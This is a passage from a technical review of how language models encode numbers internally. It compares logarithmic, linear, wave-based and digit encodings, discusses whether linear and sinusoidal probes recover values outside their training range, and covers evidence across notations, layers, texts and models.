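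Digit count was again a possible confounder. Cacioli found that log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the distance structure, while digit count explained 8% to 15%. This is better evidence against the objection about length than the letter strings are. But digit count is only one aspect of a digit encoding, and the control doesn't test whether 150 and 50 are close because they share a 5.

Cacioli's choice of values also hides short waves. From 20 upwards, all fifteen values are multiples of 10, so a wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every one of them. A good fit on these values is therefore compatible with strong waves in the units digit. He had planned a separate test for periodicity if the logarithm and its rivals fitted poorly, but they never did, so he didn't run it. In a follow-up on categories, he reports that logarithmic distance plus an extra gap at category boundaries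 fits six models better than logarithmic distance alone, so even the part of the encoding that varies slowly may not be smooth.

To find out whether the model uses this structure, he fitted a ridge probe for the logarithm and moved hidden states along its direction. With so few values, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer encodes numbers best. He therefore checked separately that the main axis of variation followed the logarithm, and tried several layers. In Llama, moving the state along the probe's direction at layer 5 changed the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as moving it along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. In Mistral, the ratios were closer together, at 2.9 for layer 13 and 2.3 for layer 22. The layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern may therefore not be the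 ones that matter for the answer, although a single direction from an underdetermined probe could also have missed the relevant information.

One explanation for the compression is that large numbers are rare in text. Cacioli counted six million integers between 1 and 1,000 in web documents and found that the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. In theory, a system with limited capacity should separate the more frequent small numbers more finely than the large ones. He notes that the link between frequency and compression is only a correlation. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues examine this link in nine models in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, using counts of integers up to 10,000.

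### Accurate reconstruction from a small share of the variance

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. They used decimals with up to 20 places and positive and negative integers with magnitudes up to 10²⁰. For each set they asked how well a linear formula recovers the value, how well the first principal component does so alone, and how much of the variance that component explains. The ranges for the integers were:

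| Provider | R², linear formula | R², first component | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.48–0.99 | −0.03–0.72 | 2–10% |
| OpenAI | 0.91–1.00 | 0.69–0.84 | 10–19% |
| Voyage AI | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73–0.83 | 28–44% |

Kutluozen and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a probe does well even though the value accounts for little of the variance. The pattern is good evidence against a linear world model, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the title, because a smooth helix is continuous and also spreads its variance over many components.

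The first component mainly separated positive from negative integers, and later components captured magnitude. This suggests that probes can fail below their training range as well as above it. If sign has its own direction, a probe trained only on positive integers has no examples from which to learn the right weight for that direction, and it might return something near 347 for −347.

### Does a logarithm look linear enough?

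Cacioli's reconciliation, that a logarithmic encoding looks linear locally, is not enough to explain the results of probes that predict a number's value. Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted the logarithm, so their results don't need it. The range from 1 to 100 spans a factor of 100, which is too wide for a logarithm to look linear. A probe that reads only ln n reaches an R² of about 0.8 on that range, while the line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J had an R² of 0.997. Fitting 50 components to 100 numbers inflates R², but 50 unrelated components would reach only about 0.5. Wallace and colleagues' linear probe on ELMo had an R² of about 0.99 on held-out numbers from 0 to 999, where ln n alone would give roughly 0.75.

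The two sides can still both be right if the vectors contain several smooth functions of the number, of which the largest resembles a logarithm. A linear probe can combine them. Suppose it can read ln n and its powers, and the training numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With the first K powers, the best fit has

R² = 1 − 4⁻ᴷ.

| Functions the probe can read | R² on 0 to 100 | Prediction for 347 | Prediction for 1,000 |
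|---|---|---|---|
| ln n | 0.750 | 106 | 133 |
| and its square | 0.938 | 159 | 236 |
| and its cube | 0.984 | 205 | 348 |
| and its fourth power | 0.996 | 243 | 458 |

Four functions are enough to nearly match the R² of GPT-J's line. Distances between the vectors would still look logarithmic if ln n accounted for most of the variance. But even the best probe in the table returns less than half the true value for 1,000. Vectors can therefore have a logarithmic geometry and still allow an almost perfect linear fit on 0 to 99. When both are true, the probe should give values far too low for larger numbers.

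### Pairs of numbers that separate the accounts

Distances between a few well-chosen pairs of numbers would test the four accounts more directly. The table gives the distances that a simple version of each account predicts. Each account has its own units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The circles have a radius of 1.

| Encoding | 10 and 20 | 110 and 120 | 100 and 200 | 199 and 200 |
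|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| One wave of period 100 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.06 |
| One circle per digit | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

In a digit encoding, 199 and 200 are further apart than 100 and 200, because all three digits change.

Cacioli's values include the first and third pairs but not the second or fourth. Logarithmic and digit encodings both predict that the first and third distances are equal, so comparing those two pairs can't distinguish the encodings. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured distances between GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99. The distances grew more slowly than the difference between the numbers, with a visible pattern that repeated every 10. The slower growth rules out a purely linear encoding in that range, and the repeating pattern rules out a purely logarithmic one.

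### Several encodings at once

It takes a mixture of encodings to fit all of these results. One part changes slowly and orders numbers by size, with larger numbers spaced closer together. The other consists of faster waves or digit features that identify the exact number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds such a mixture in models' similarity judgments, which combine numerical distance on a logarithmic scale with the number of characters that differ. Context reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it.

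The features a model encodes about a number need not interfere with each other. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found an angle of 88.8° between the directions for size and for odd versus even in Qwen2.5-Math. They used only the numbers 1 to 9. The result shows that the two features can be separate, but it doesn't show that training separated them, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90°.

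Different tasks may also use different parts of a number's encoding. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers between 10 and 99. The vectors lay on a curve, but replacing only the component along one direction at layer 13 switched the model's choice as intended in 94% of held-out cases. Position along this direction followed a roughly logarithmic curve. The test numbers were at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so the comparison needed only approximate size. Addition needs every digit, which may be why waves matter more there. They also found a similar direction for 100 to 999, but they fitted it separately, so it is still unknown whether one direction works for both ranges.

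Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied the same three models as the helix study, also with operands from 0 to 99. They compared six shapes at the "=" token for the operands, the answer and many related quantities. All 338 clear results favoured either a torus, which combines two circles, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value. None of the six shapes was logarithmic, so the results refine the helix account but don't settle the dispute over compression. They also caution that a shape found for one quantity may be inherited from related ones. They counted the shape as inherited in 81% of 1,330 cases, because removing related quantities from the vectors did not strengthen the evidence for it. Only 46 cases passed all their tests, including a test of whether the shape affects the answer.

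A probe's errors would follow a different pattern on a ribbon than on a helix. On a helix, adding 100 to a number always raises the probe's prediction by the same amount. On a ribbon, the waves grow with the number, so the increase depends on the number's last two digits. The prediction would still rise as much from 47 to 147 as from 147 to 247, whereas with a logarithmic slow part, each further increase would be smaller.

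Waves can also improve a probe's fit to a compressed encoding without making it accurate outside the training range. Adding a wave with period 100 to ln n raises the probe's R² on 0 to 100 from 0.75 to 0.93, but the probe returns 85 for 347 and 130 for 1,000. The short waves may continue even where the slowly varying part fails, since GPT-J's peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were measured on numbers up to 360, past the break in its main axis at 100. A probe for the last digit might therefore read the 7 in 347 correctly from the same vector that a value probe reads as 85.

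## Whether one number map serves all notations, texts, layers and models

Researchers who call a number encoding universal usually mean that different models or layers share it. To work outside its training range, a probe needs a different kind of universality, in which the encoding follows the same rule for large numbers as for small ones.

| Universality across | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Notations | Fit a probe on 570, test it on 5.7 × 10² |
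| Models | Compare the number embeddings of two models |
| Layers | Fit a probe at layer 5, test it at layer 10 |
| Texts | Fit a probe on sums, test it on recipes |
| Values | Fit a probe on 100 to 499, test it on 500 to 999 |

Perfect results on the first four tests would not settle the last one. Suppose one probe reads every integer from 0 to 999 correctly in any notation and any text, at every layer of every model. It would get the same results on models that have the same vectors for these integers but reuse the vector for 999 for every larger number, because none of the four tests includes a number above 999. On those models, the probe would return 999 for a million. Conversely, if every model had a perfectly linear encoding along its own direction, each model's probe would work for numbers of any size but fail on the other models.

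### Two ways of writing the same number

Yuchi and colleagues compared ordinary numerals with scientific notation, using integers of two to nine digits. In each prompt, they asked which of two numbers was larger, with one number in each notation. The probes predicted log₂ of the value. In Mistral 7B, a probe fitted on both notations together had an R² above 0.998 on new examples, with a median error of about 2.3% of the value. Probes fitted on only one notation were less accurate on the other, with an R² of 0.56 from ordinary numerals to scientific notation and 0.34 in the other direction.

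These scores are worse than they may look. With eight equally common lengths, log₂ of the value has a variance of about 58.6, so an R² of 0.56 means a typical error of

√(0.44 × 58.6) ≈ 5.1

on the log₂ scale, which is a factor of about 34. For an R² of 0.34, the factor is about 75. A probe that only counted digits would have an R² of 0.99 on the same numbers. The true errors may be larger still, because the paper equates R² with the squared correlation, which ignores errors of offset and scale. For least squares, the two are equal on the training data but not on new data.

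Yuchi and colleagues describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined, because each has seen only one kind of data. The span argument applies to notation as it does to size. Suppose a model stores the logarithm x of an ordinary numeral as (x, 0), and that of a numeral in scientific notation as (0, x). A probe with weights (1, 1) reads both perfectly, but a ridge probe fitted only on ordinary numerals learns (1, 0) and returns 0 for every number in scientific notation. The mixed probe's high score therefore shows that one formula can read both notations, but not that the model stores them in the same way. The choice of layer may also have lowered the transfer scores, because Yuchi and colleagues picked the best layer for each probe separately, and the best layers for scientific notation were near the end of the network.

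Training and test numbers both range from two to nine digits, so none of these scores measures extrapolation. Scientific notation would suit such a test well. The exponents in this dataset run from 1 to 8, so a researcher could fit a probe on exponents 1 to 5 and test it on 6 to 8. If the part before the exponent always had the same number of digits, the value would increase by up to a thousandfold while the numeral kept the same form.

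Hu and colleagues found a similar separation for the numbers 1 to 9. Digits and English number words occupied distinct regions of the models' vector space, but their layouts were nearly parallel. The same was broadly true of different tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main axes of one task's vectors usually explained less than 20% of the variance in another's, yet linear maps brought the two into close agreement, with typical correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. The numbers therefore keep a similar arrangement relative to one another across tasks, but their position in the space changes. Because a probe depends on position, it would also need the linear map to work on a new task.

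Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that models answer far fewer numerical questions correctly when the numbers appear in scripts or formats that are rare in training text. Giving examples in the prompt, or matching the unfamiliar numerals to familiar ones, greatly narrows the gap. The study measured answers, not hidden states, so the errors could come from how models encode the numbers or from a later step.

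### A probe built from waves

Kadlčík and colleagues made the case that different models encode numbers in the same way. They studied the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their sinusoidal probe, which returns the highest-scoring integer from 0 to 999, scores each integer i by this formula:

score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in h).

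Here s(i) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i. The matrix W_in reduces the embedding h to 100 entries, the matrix W_out maps s(i) to 100 entries, and the score measures how well the two resulting vectors match. Training adjusts only W_in and W_out.

An ordinary classifier needs at least one example of 37 to learn weights for the answer "37". A model has only one embedding for 37, so holding it out leaves the classifier with no example. The sinusoidal probe can still score 37, because it computes the waves for 37 with the same formula as for every other integer.

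In 20-fold cross-validation on numbers from 0 to 999, the probe was nearly perfect on most of the models and did better than linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. As controls, Kadlčík and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random vectors and, separately, shuffled the real embeddings among the numbers. Accuracy was zero in both cases, so the probe's flexibility alone can't explain its success.

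In Llama 3 1B, the probe decoded only 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. Two of these, 0 and 999, are the only integers that always lie just outside the training range when held out.

Two cases in one model are weak evidence, and zero may be a special case. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, fitted a similar probe to the names of weekdays and months, leaving out one name at a time. The probe missed only the first name in each list, even when the researchers reversed the order, and they suspect that it has trouble with the label 0. It read the last name correctly, one step beyond its training labels. But weekdays and months repeat, so a purely periodic encoding is enough to take that step, which it would not be for integers.

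OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the pattern across models. Its embeddings show little of the regular wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Still, the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so clear waves in the embeddings aren't necessary for accurate arithmetic. The follow-up study left out this model and all others above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware.

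### How similar the models are

The follow-up study compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. A probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another, because their embeddings can differ in length and have unrelated coordinates. The study therefore measured how similar each pair of number embeddings was within each model, then compared these similarities across models. The similarities matched more closely for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, though some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

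They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in every model. The match is exact because they chose 63 as the largest cutoff at which all the models agreed, but it is still far from chance. A sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, so two random sets of 63 would share only about 8.

Neither comparison provides evidence about how models treat numbers from 1,000 up. Any 1,000 vectors can be written exactly as a sum of waves that repeat every 1,000 steps, whatever rule produced them, so two models could have identical spectra on 0 to 999 and treat larger numbers quite differently.

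The finding also applies only to models that group digits, because models with one token per digit have no single embedding for 37 to compare. According to *MoMaTune* (2026), a study of how language models handle numerical records, the models with one token per digit include Mistral, Gemma 4, Qwen and Llama 2.

### From one layer to the next

Within a single model, the same probe can be used at different layers, because all the hidden states have the same number of entries. For this, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* introduced a stricter sinusoidal probe. It gives each entry of z = W_in h a single wave:

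score(i) = z₁a₁ sin(φ₁ + f₁i) + z₂a₂ sin(φ₂ + f₂i) + …

Training sets the amplitude a, phase φ and frequency f of each wave. The earlier probe used fixed frequencies and could mix them freely.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted at one middle layer worked very well at the other middle layers on numbers it had not seen, but it did not carry over to the first or last layer. Across six models, probes fitted on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the layer left out when it was a middle layer.

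Each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so information about a number passes from one layer to the next unless something overwrites it. The study attributes most of the consistency across layers to this, so agreement between layers isn't independent confirmation of one encoding. It is also limited evidence about extrapolation, because the hidden state for 5,000 could be just as stable from layer to layer as the one for 500 while following a different rule.

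The first and last layers of the Llama model also spread the information over many waves, while a few are enough in the middle layers. A probe fitted on embeddings, like that of Kadlčík and colleagues, may therefore need refitting before it works on hidden states, even though a probe of the same design works on both.

### Sums, recipes and scientific papers

Most number probes use artificial prompts such as short sums. The follow-up study compared probes fitted on such prompts with probes fitted on ordinary text. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes fitted on ordinary text also worked on sums, but the ones fitted on sums did poorly on ordinary text. More varied text apparently keeps the probe from relying on features that accompany numbers in only one kind of prompt.

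The "ordinary text" in the study consists of almost 700,000 passages from four domains, and about 84% of them belong to the arithmetic domain, mainly word problems. Another 15% are medical codes, whose digits are labels rather than quantities. Recipes and dates make up only 1%. Unless the researchers sampled the domains evenly, the results mostly reflect mathematical prose.

Results on other real text are weaker. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on 4,000 examples of numbers in scientific papers. It had an R² of 0.51 on new examples and a median error of 19%. They suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, so that one linear formula can't read them all. They also attribute the much smaller error on their artificial prompts to overfitting to a specific prompt format.

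Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, trained ridge probes to predict an easier target, the order of magnitude of numbers in web pages. R² was above 0.93 on the training examples in all three models, but the best scores on new examples were 0.54 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 for Qwen3 4B. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, R² on new examples was negative. They blame overfitting, which is plausible because they had 4,000 training examples for vectors with 3,584 entries. A lightly penalised regression tends to predict new data especially badly when it has about as many weights as training examples.

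These weak scores therefore don't show that the models lack a common encoding across texts. The sinusoidal probes recovered exact values in varied contexts, but they were used on single-token numbers and had far more text available. Running both kinds of probe on the same passages, numbers and models would show how much of the gap comes from the probe, but no one seems to have done this.

### Shared peaks without a shared geometry

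Similar spectra might reflect the text that models learn from, and not an encoding that the models can use. Fu and colleagues tested this possibility. They treated the embeddings e(n) of the N integers from 0 to N − 1 as a sequence and computed the strength of each frequency ν:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The power at that frequency is |F(ν)|². Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in transformers, in other kinds of language model and in GloVe. They also appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each embedding with how often the number occurs in the training text. Writers probably use round numbers more often than neighbouring numbers, which would be enough to produce such peaks.

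A peak at period 10 therefore doesn't guarantee that the embeddings separate numbers by their last digit. To test that, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a linear probe for categories, to predict the remainder of n after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect result:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

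Let Φ_T be the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Their theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder better than chance. It also shows that however large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with that much power from which no linear probe can predict the remainder noticeably better than chance.

The proof of the first half groups the numbers by remainder and averages the vectors in each group. Φ_T divided by N equals the average squared distance of these group averages from the overall average, so if Φ_T is zero, all the group averages coincide. The best weights for a logistic regression are then zero. However, the statement does not hold for every linear rule. If three even numbers have the positions −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both averages are 0, but a rule that labels negative positions even and positive positions odd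 is right for four of the six numbers.

The second half uses the embedding Ar + Bm from earlier, with remainder r and block m. The power at period T depends on A and not on B. If B is large enough, the numbers lie along a line in their usual order, so the remainders run 0, 1, …, T − 1 again and again. A linear classifier can only cut this line into T intervals and give each a single label. Every complete cycle inside an interval contains each remainder once, so the classifier is right about 1/T of the time, and the cuts add at most T − 1 correct answers:

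accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)/N.

For last digits on 0 to 999, the limit is 10.9%.

This construction also shows that a high κ for the last digit in the remainder test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a value probe to work on larger numbers. With T = 10 and B = 10A, the encoding is linear and a value probe extrapolates, but no linear probe can read the last digit with more than 10.9% accuracy. With B = 0, the encoding repeats, so a value probe fails even though a linear probe reads the last digit perfectly.

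### What makes the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. A transformer reached a κ of 96% for odd versus even and 85% for the last digit. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, reached 95% and 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance on both, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The groups overlapped because the LSTM's vectors varied too much within each group and too unevenly across directions. Adding connections that let information bypass layers raised its scores to 85% and 39%.

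They also altered the training text in ways that removed particular clues about numbers. All the resulting transformers had nearly the same spectrum, but the last digit was much easier to read in some than in others:

| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
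| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | chance |

The peaks can arise just from how often each number appears in text, while the readable arrangement also depends on the words and other numbers around it. Agreement on the top 63 frequencies is therefore weaker evidence of a common encoding, since models trained on similar text should share many peaks anyway. The accurate value probes are better evidence, because how often a number appears could not by itself identify the number.

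The tokenizer also affects how models encode numbers. When the researchers trained transformers only on additions of up to nine digits, split into groups of three, the embeddings developed the usual periods with both training methods they tried. Each group of the answer is the remainder when the sum of two groups plus any carry is divided by 1,000, so an encoding that starts again after 999 is useful. It had no such use in additions whose numbers and answers each fit in one token, and there the spectrum varied with the training method and the random starting weights.

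The periods that appear depend on both the numbers' values and the numeral system. Models trained on base-10 addition separated numbers by their remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained on base 15 did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spectral peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

Large pretrained models agree closely on the last digit but not on other remainders:

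| Model | κ, last digit | κ, division by 3 | κ, division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

So even on the same range of values, universality across models holds for some properties of a number and fails for others.

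### Reading longer numbers piece by piece

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* also examined numbers from a thousand up to 10¹⁸, which take two to six tokens. The researchers inserted these numbers into BBC news articles and used sinusoidal probes to try to recover each token from the hidden state of the last one. In Llama 3.2 1B, they recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

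TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into tokens, had given much weaker results. It recovered number tokens no more than two steps back, and only about half the time.

The probes' answers still never exceed 999. To read 123,456, one probe returns 123 and another returns 456, and the researcher combines them. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so 12,345 becomes 123 and 45, and the correct combination depends on the length of the last piece:

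value = 123 × 10² + 45 = 12,345.

This is good evidence that a hidden state can hold a large number in pieces, as in a digit encoding with groups of three digits. But the study fitted these probes on multi-token numbers and did not test whether a probe trained on 0 to 999 could predict the value of a number like 12,345.

Fu and colleagues tested remainders on numbers up to 999,999, also at the last token. For Llama 3 8B, κ was 99.1% for the last digit, 98.5% for the last two digits and 92.1% for the last three. The last token often determines these remainders, even though it doesn't determine the whole number. For example, the last token of 345,912 is "912", which is the remainder after division by 1,000.

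Suppose the test numbers are evenly spread from 1,000 to 999,999. About 90% of them have six digits, so their last token contains the last three digits. About 9% have five digits, and their last token contains only the last two. A probe that could read only the digits in the last token and guessed the rest would be right 100% of the time for the last digit, 99% for the last two digits and 91% for the last three. Llama's scores are very close to these, so they are weak evidence that information passes from one token to the next. GPT-2 reached 98.1% on the last three digits, but its tokenizer splits numbers less regularly, so the same calculation doesn't apply.

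### Splitting the range at 500

A researcher could test whether the sinusoidal probe extrapolates by changing only the train-test split. The probe would be fitted on the embeddings of 100 to 499 and tested on those of 500 to 999, instead of holding out fifty random integers at a time. Numbers in both ranges have the same number of digits and tokens.

A standard classifier would include the answers 500 to 999 during training and learn to avoid them, because they are never correct. Kadlčík and colleagues prevent this by having their probe compare only the training numbers with one another during training, then choose from all 1,000 at test time. Keeping this rule would leave the larger answers available without giving the probe any information about them. Holding out a few numbers between 100 and 499 would also help. If the probe predicts 847 for 347, it is wrongly choosing answers above 499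 even for numbers inside the training range.

A failure could still come from the probe. Suppose the embeddings contain a perfect wave of period 10, but the version of the probe with adjustable frequencies learns a period of 10.02. The two waves drift apart by about 0.07° per number. If they line up at 300, the middle of the training range, they differ by 14° at 499. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the circle, so the probe gets the last digit right as long as the difference is below 18°, which holds throughout training. The difference passes 18° at about 550, where the probe starts getting the last digit wrong, and reaches 50° at 999. Random folds would expose this drift during training, because they include numbers from the whole range.

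The errors would help identify the cause. With drift, the last digit is correct just above 500 and wrong further out. If the probe instead has no signal for the hundreds that continues above 499, it can get the last two digits right everywhere and still be off by a multiple of 100.

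## Whether the model itself can use numbers outside the range

The language model never uses the probe, so either can fail on larger numbers while the other succeeds. Testing both on the same numbers can give four results:

| Probe | Model's answers | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | One formula reads the encoding on both ranges, though the model may rely on other information |
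| Wrong | Right | Usable information about the numbers is present, but the probe misses it |
| Right | Wrong | The value is readable, but the model doesn't use it or goes wrong in a later step |
| Wrong | Wrong | The encoding may change outside the range, or the two failures may have separate causes |

The three-entry example from earlier can produce the second result, because a later layer that adds the first and third entries gets 10 from the vector for 10, while the ridge probe fitted on 0 to 6 returns 6. If the model and the original probe both fail but a refitted probe works on larger held-out values, something other than missing information caused the model's failure.

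The probe and the model also have different training ranges. Researchers choose the probe's range, but the text used to train a general language model contains numbers of many sizes. A model's correct answer about 5,000 therefore doesn't show that it extrapolates, even if the probe's range stops at 999. Researchers know a model's range only if they control its training.

The third result occurs even with familiar numbers. Yuchi and colleagues' models picked the larger of two numbers in different notations only 50% to 70% of the time, although probes could read the values. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that probes can recover the correct result of a calculation when the model writes a wrong one. The probe might be doing the arithmetic itself, which is easy for a linear probe if the task is addition. If u · h gives one number and v · h gives the other, then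 (u + v) · h gives their sum, whether or not the model adds them. The paper's probes recovered results less well than input numbers, which counts against this explanation, but the paper does not conclude that the model holds a clean representation of the correct answer.

### A readable value that the answer doesn't depend on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers from scratch to find digits in other number bases. Each prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D. The answer is

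y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In base 16, for instance, 255 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1. The formula suggests a method: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder.

Darade and Thorat set aside 100 numbers and 5 bases and tested their models only on combinations of the two. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy. But each test number had appeared in training with the other 24 bases, so this shows only that the models can combine familiar numbers and bases in new ways. Darade and Thorat acknowledge that it "does not prove unbounded algorithmic generalization". The prompts have only three digit positions for N, so N can't exceed 999.

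Linear probes seemed to confirm the method. At the token for D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. To test whether the answer depends on this quotient, the researchers ran the model on one prompt but replaced the vectors that the answer positions read from the D token with those from a second prompt. If the answer positions read the quotient there, the answer should change when the second prompt has a different N.

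| What differs in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore take only the digit position from this token, and N and B reach them mainly by separate routes. The model may still divide N by Bᴰ at the answer positions, which the study didn't analyse in detail. The probes could also recover the quotient fairly well from networks with random weights, so training explains only part of their success.

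Changing this quotient at that token leaves the answer unchanged, so a probe's failure to read the quotient in larger numbers would be a poor guide to the model's answers. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with 9999, only the final 9 affected the sum, and Cacioli found that the layer with the clearest logarithmic pattern had little influence on comparisons.

### Readable numbers and poor retrieval

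Text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search, also allow a comparison between reading a number and using it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on questions such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 220 and 180. A model was right if the question's vector was more similar to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong answer's. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. It fell from 55.9% for one-digit integers to 50.0% for four-digit ones.

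They also fitted a linear probe for the number on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. By their scores, numbers were easier to decode from older encoder models such as RoBERTa, but embedding models built on large language models did better at retrieval (56% against 51%). They conclude that numerical information isn't necessarily more useful when it is easier to decode.

The probe scores don't support that ranking. Deng and colleagues report adjusted R², which corrects for the number of weights:

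adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1),

where n is the number of examples and p the number of vector entries. It can't exceed 1 if there are more examples than weights, yet all 13 published scores do, with values from 1.01 to 4.98. This happens if p is larger than n, and a higher score then means a worse fit for vectors of the same length. With 300 test answers, which is 30% of 1,000, the published scores correspond to an ordinary R² of about 0.7 to 0.9 for the six open models built on language models, and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the encoders. On this reading, the same group does better at both decoding and retrieval.

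However, those six models picked the right answer only 51% to 54% of the time on the original integers from 1 to 999, despite the high R². The retrieval test compares whole vectors, so a number that is readable along one direction may barely affect the result. Encoding the value accurately is also not enough, because 220 and 180 are both 20 away from 200, and a vector that did not encode the word "above" would favour neither.

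### Sums longer than those in training

In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained open Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to add numbers of up to ten digits. When they tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 sums in which one number had 11 to 15 digits, it got none of them exactly right.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. Given 83,186,863,480 + 3, a model trained on single digits answered 8,318,686,351. It had dropped the eleventh digit and added 3 to the rest. Doing the same for 39,682,995,318 + 2 would give 3,968,299,533, but the model's answer was one higher. The extra 1 is the carry from 8 + 2, so the eleventh digit affected the answer even though the model dropped it.

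The boundary depended more on how many tokens a number took than on its size. A model that read digits in groups of three was right about 90% of the time when one number had eleven digits and the other had up to eight. Ten-digit and eleven-digit numbers both take four tokens. Accuracy fell to zero when a number needed a fifth token.

Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, show more directly that a model can fail even when it has all the information it needs. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on sums and differences of up to 12 digits. Some versions also received a copy of each digit at the step where it was needed, either as a plain code or as part of a learned number vector with a separate slot for each decimal place.

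| Input | 12 digits | 14 digits | 16 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens only | 92.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With plain digit codes | 99.0% | 100% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
| With learned number vectors | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |

The plain codes add no information about the numbers, because every digit is already in the prompt. They only remove the need to find the right digits to add. So the first version failed at 14 digits because it didn't locate the right digits, and a probe for a number's value would not have revealed this.

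### Word problems with larger numbers

Larger numbers can also disrupt steps that don't depend on their size. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) introduces GSM-Ranges, a test built from 100 word problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions in which about 95% of the numbers are below 1,000. The researchers replaced the numbers at six levels, from numbers with the same number of digits as the originals at level 1 to numbers between 1 million and 10 million at level 6. In problems with multiplication, they enlarged only one side of the multiplication.

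GPT-4o translated each wrong solution into a computer program to separate faulty reasoning from faulty arithmetic. If the program gave the right answer, the tested model had chosen the right steps and only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, the error was counted as logical. From level 1 to level 6, logical errors rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by about 4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly at all in GPT-4o. So the weaker models chose wrong steps more often at level 6 than at level 1, although the correct steps were the same at every level.

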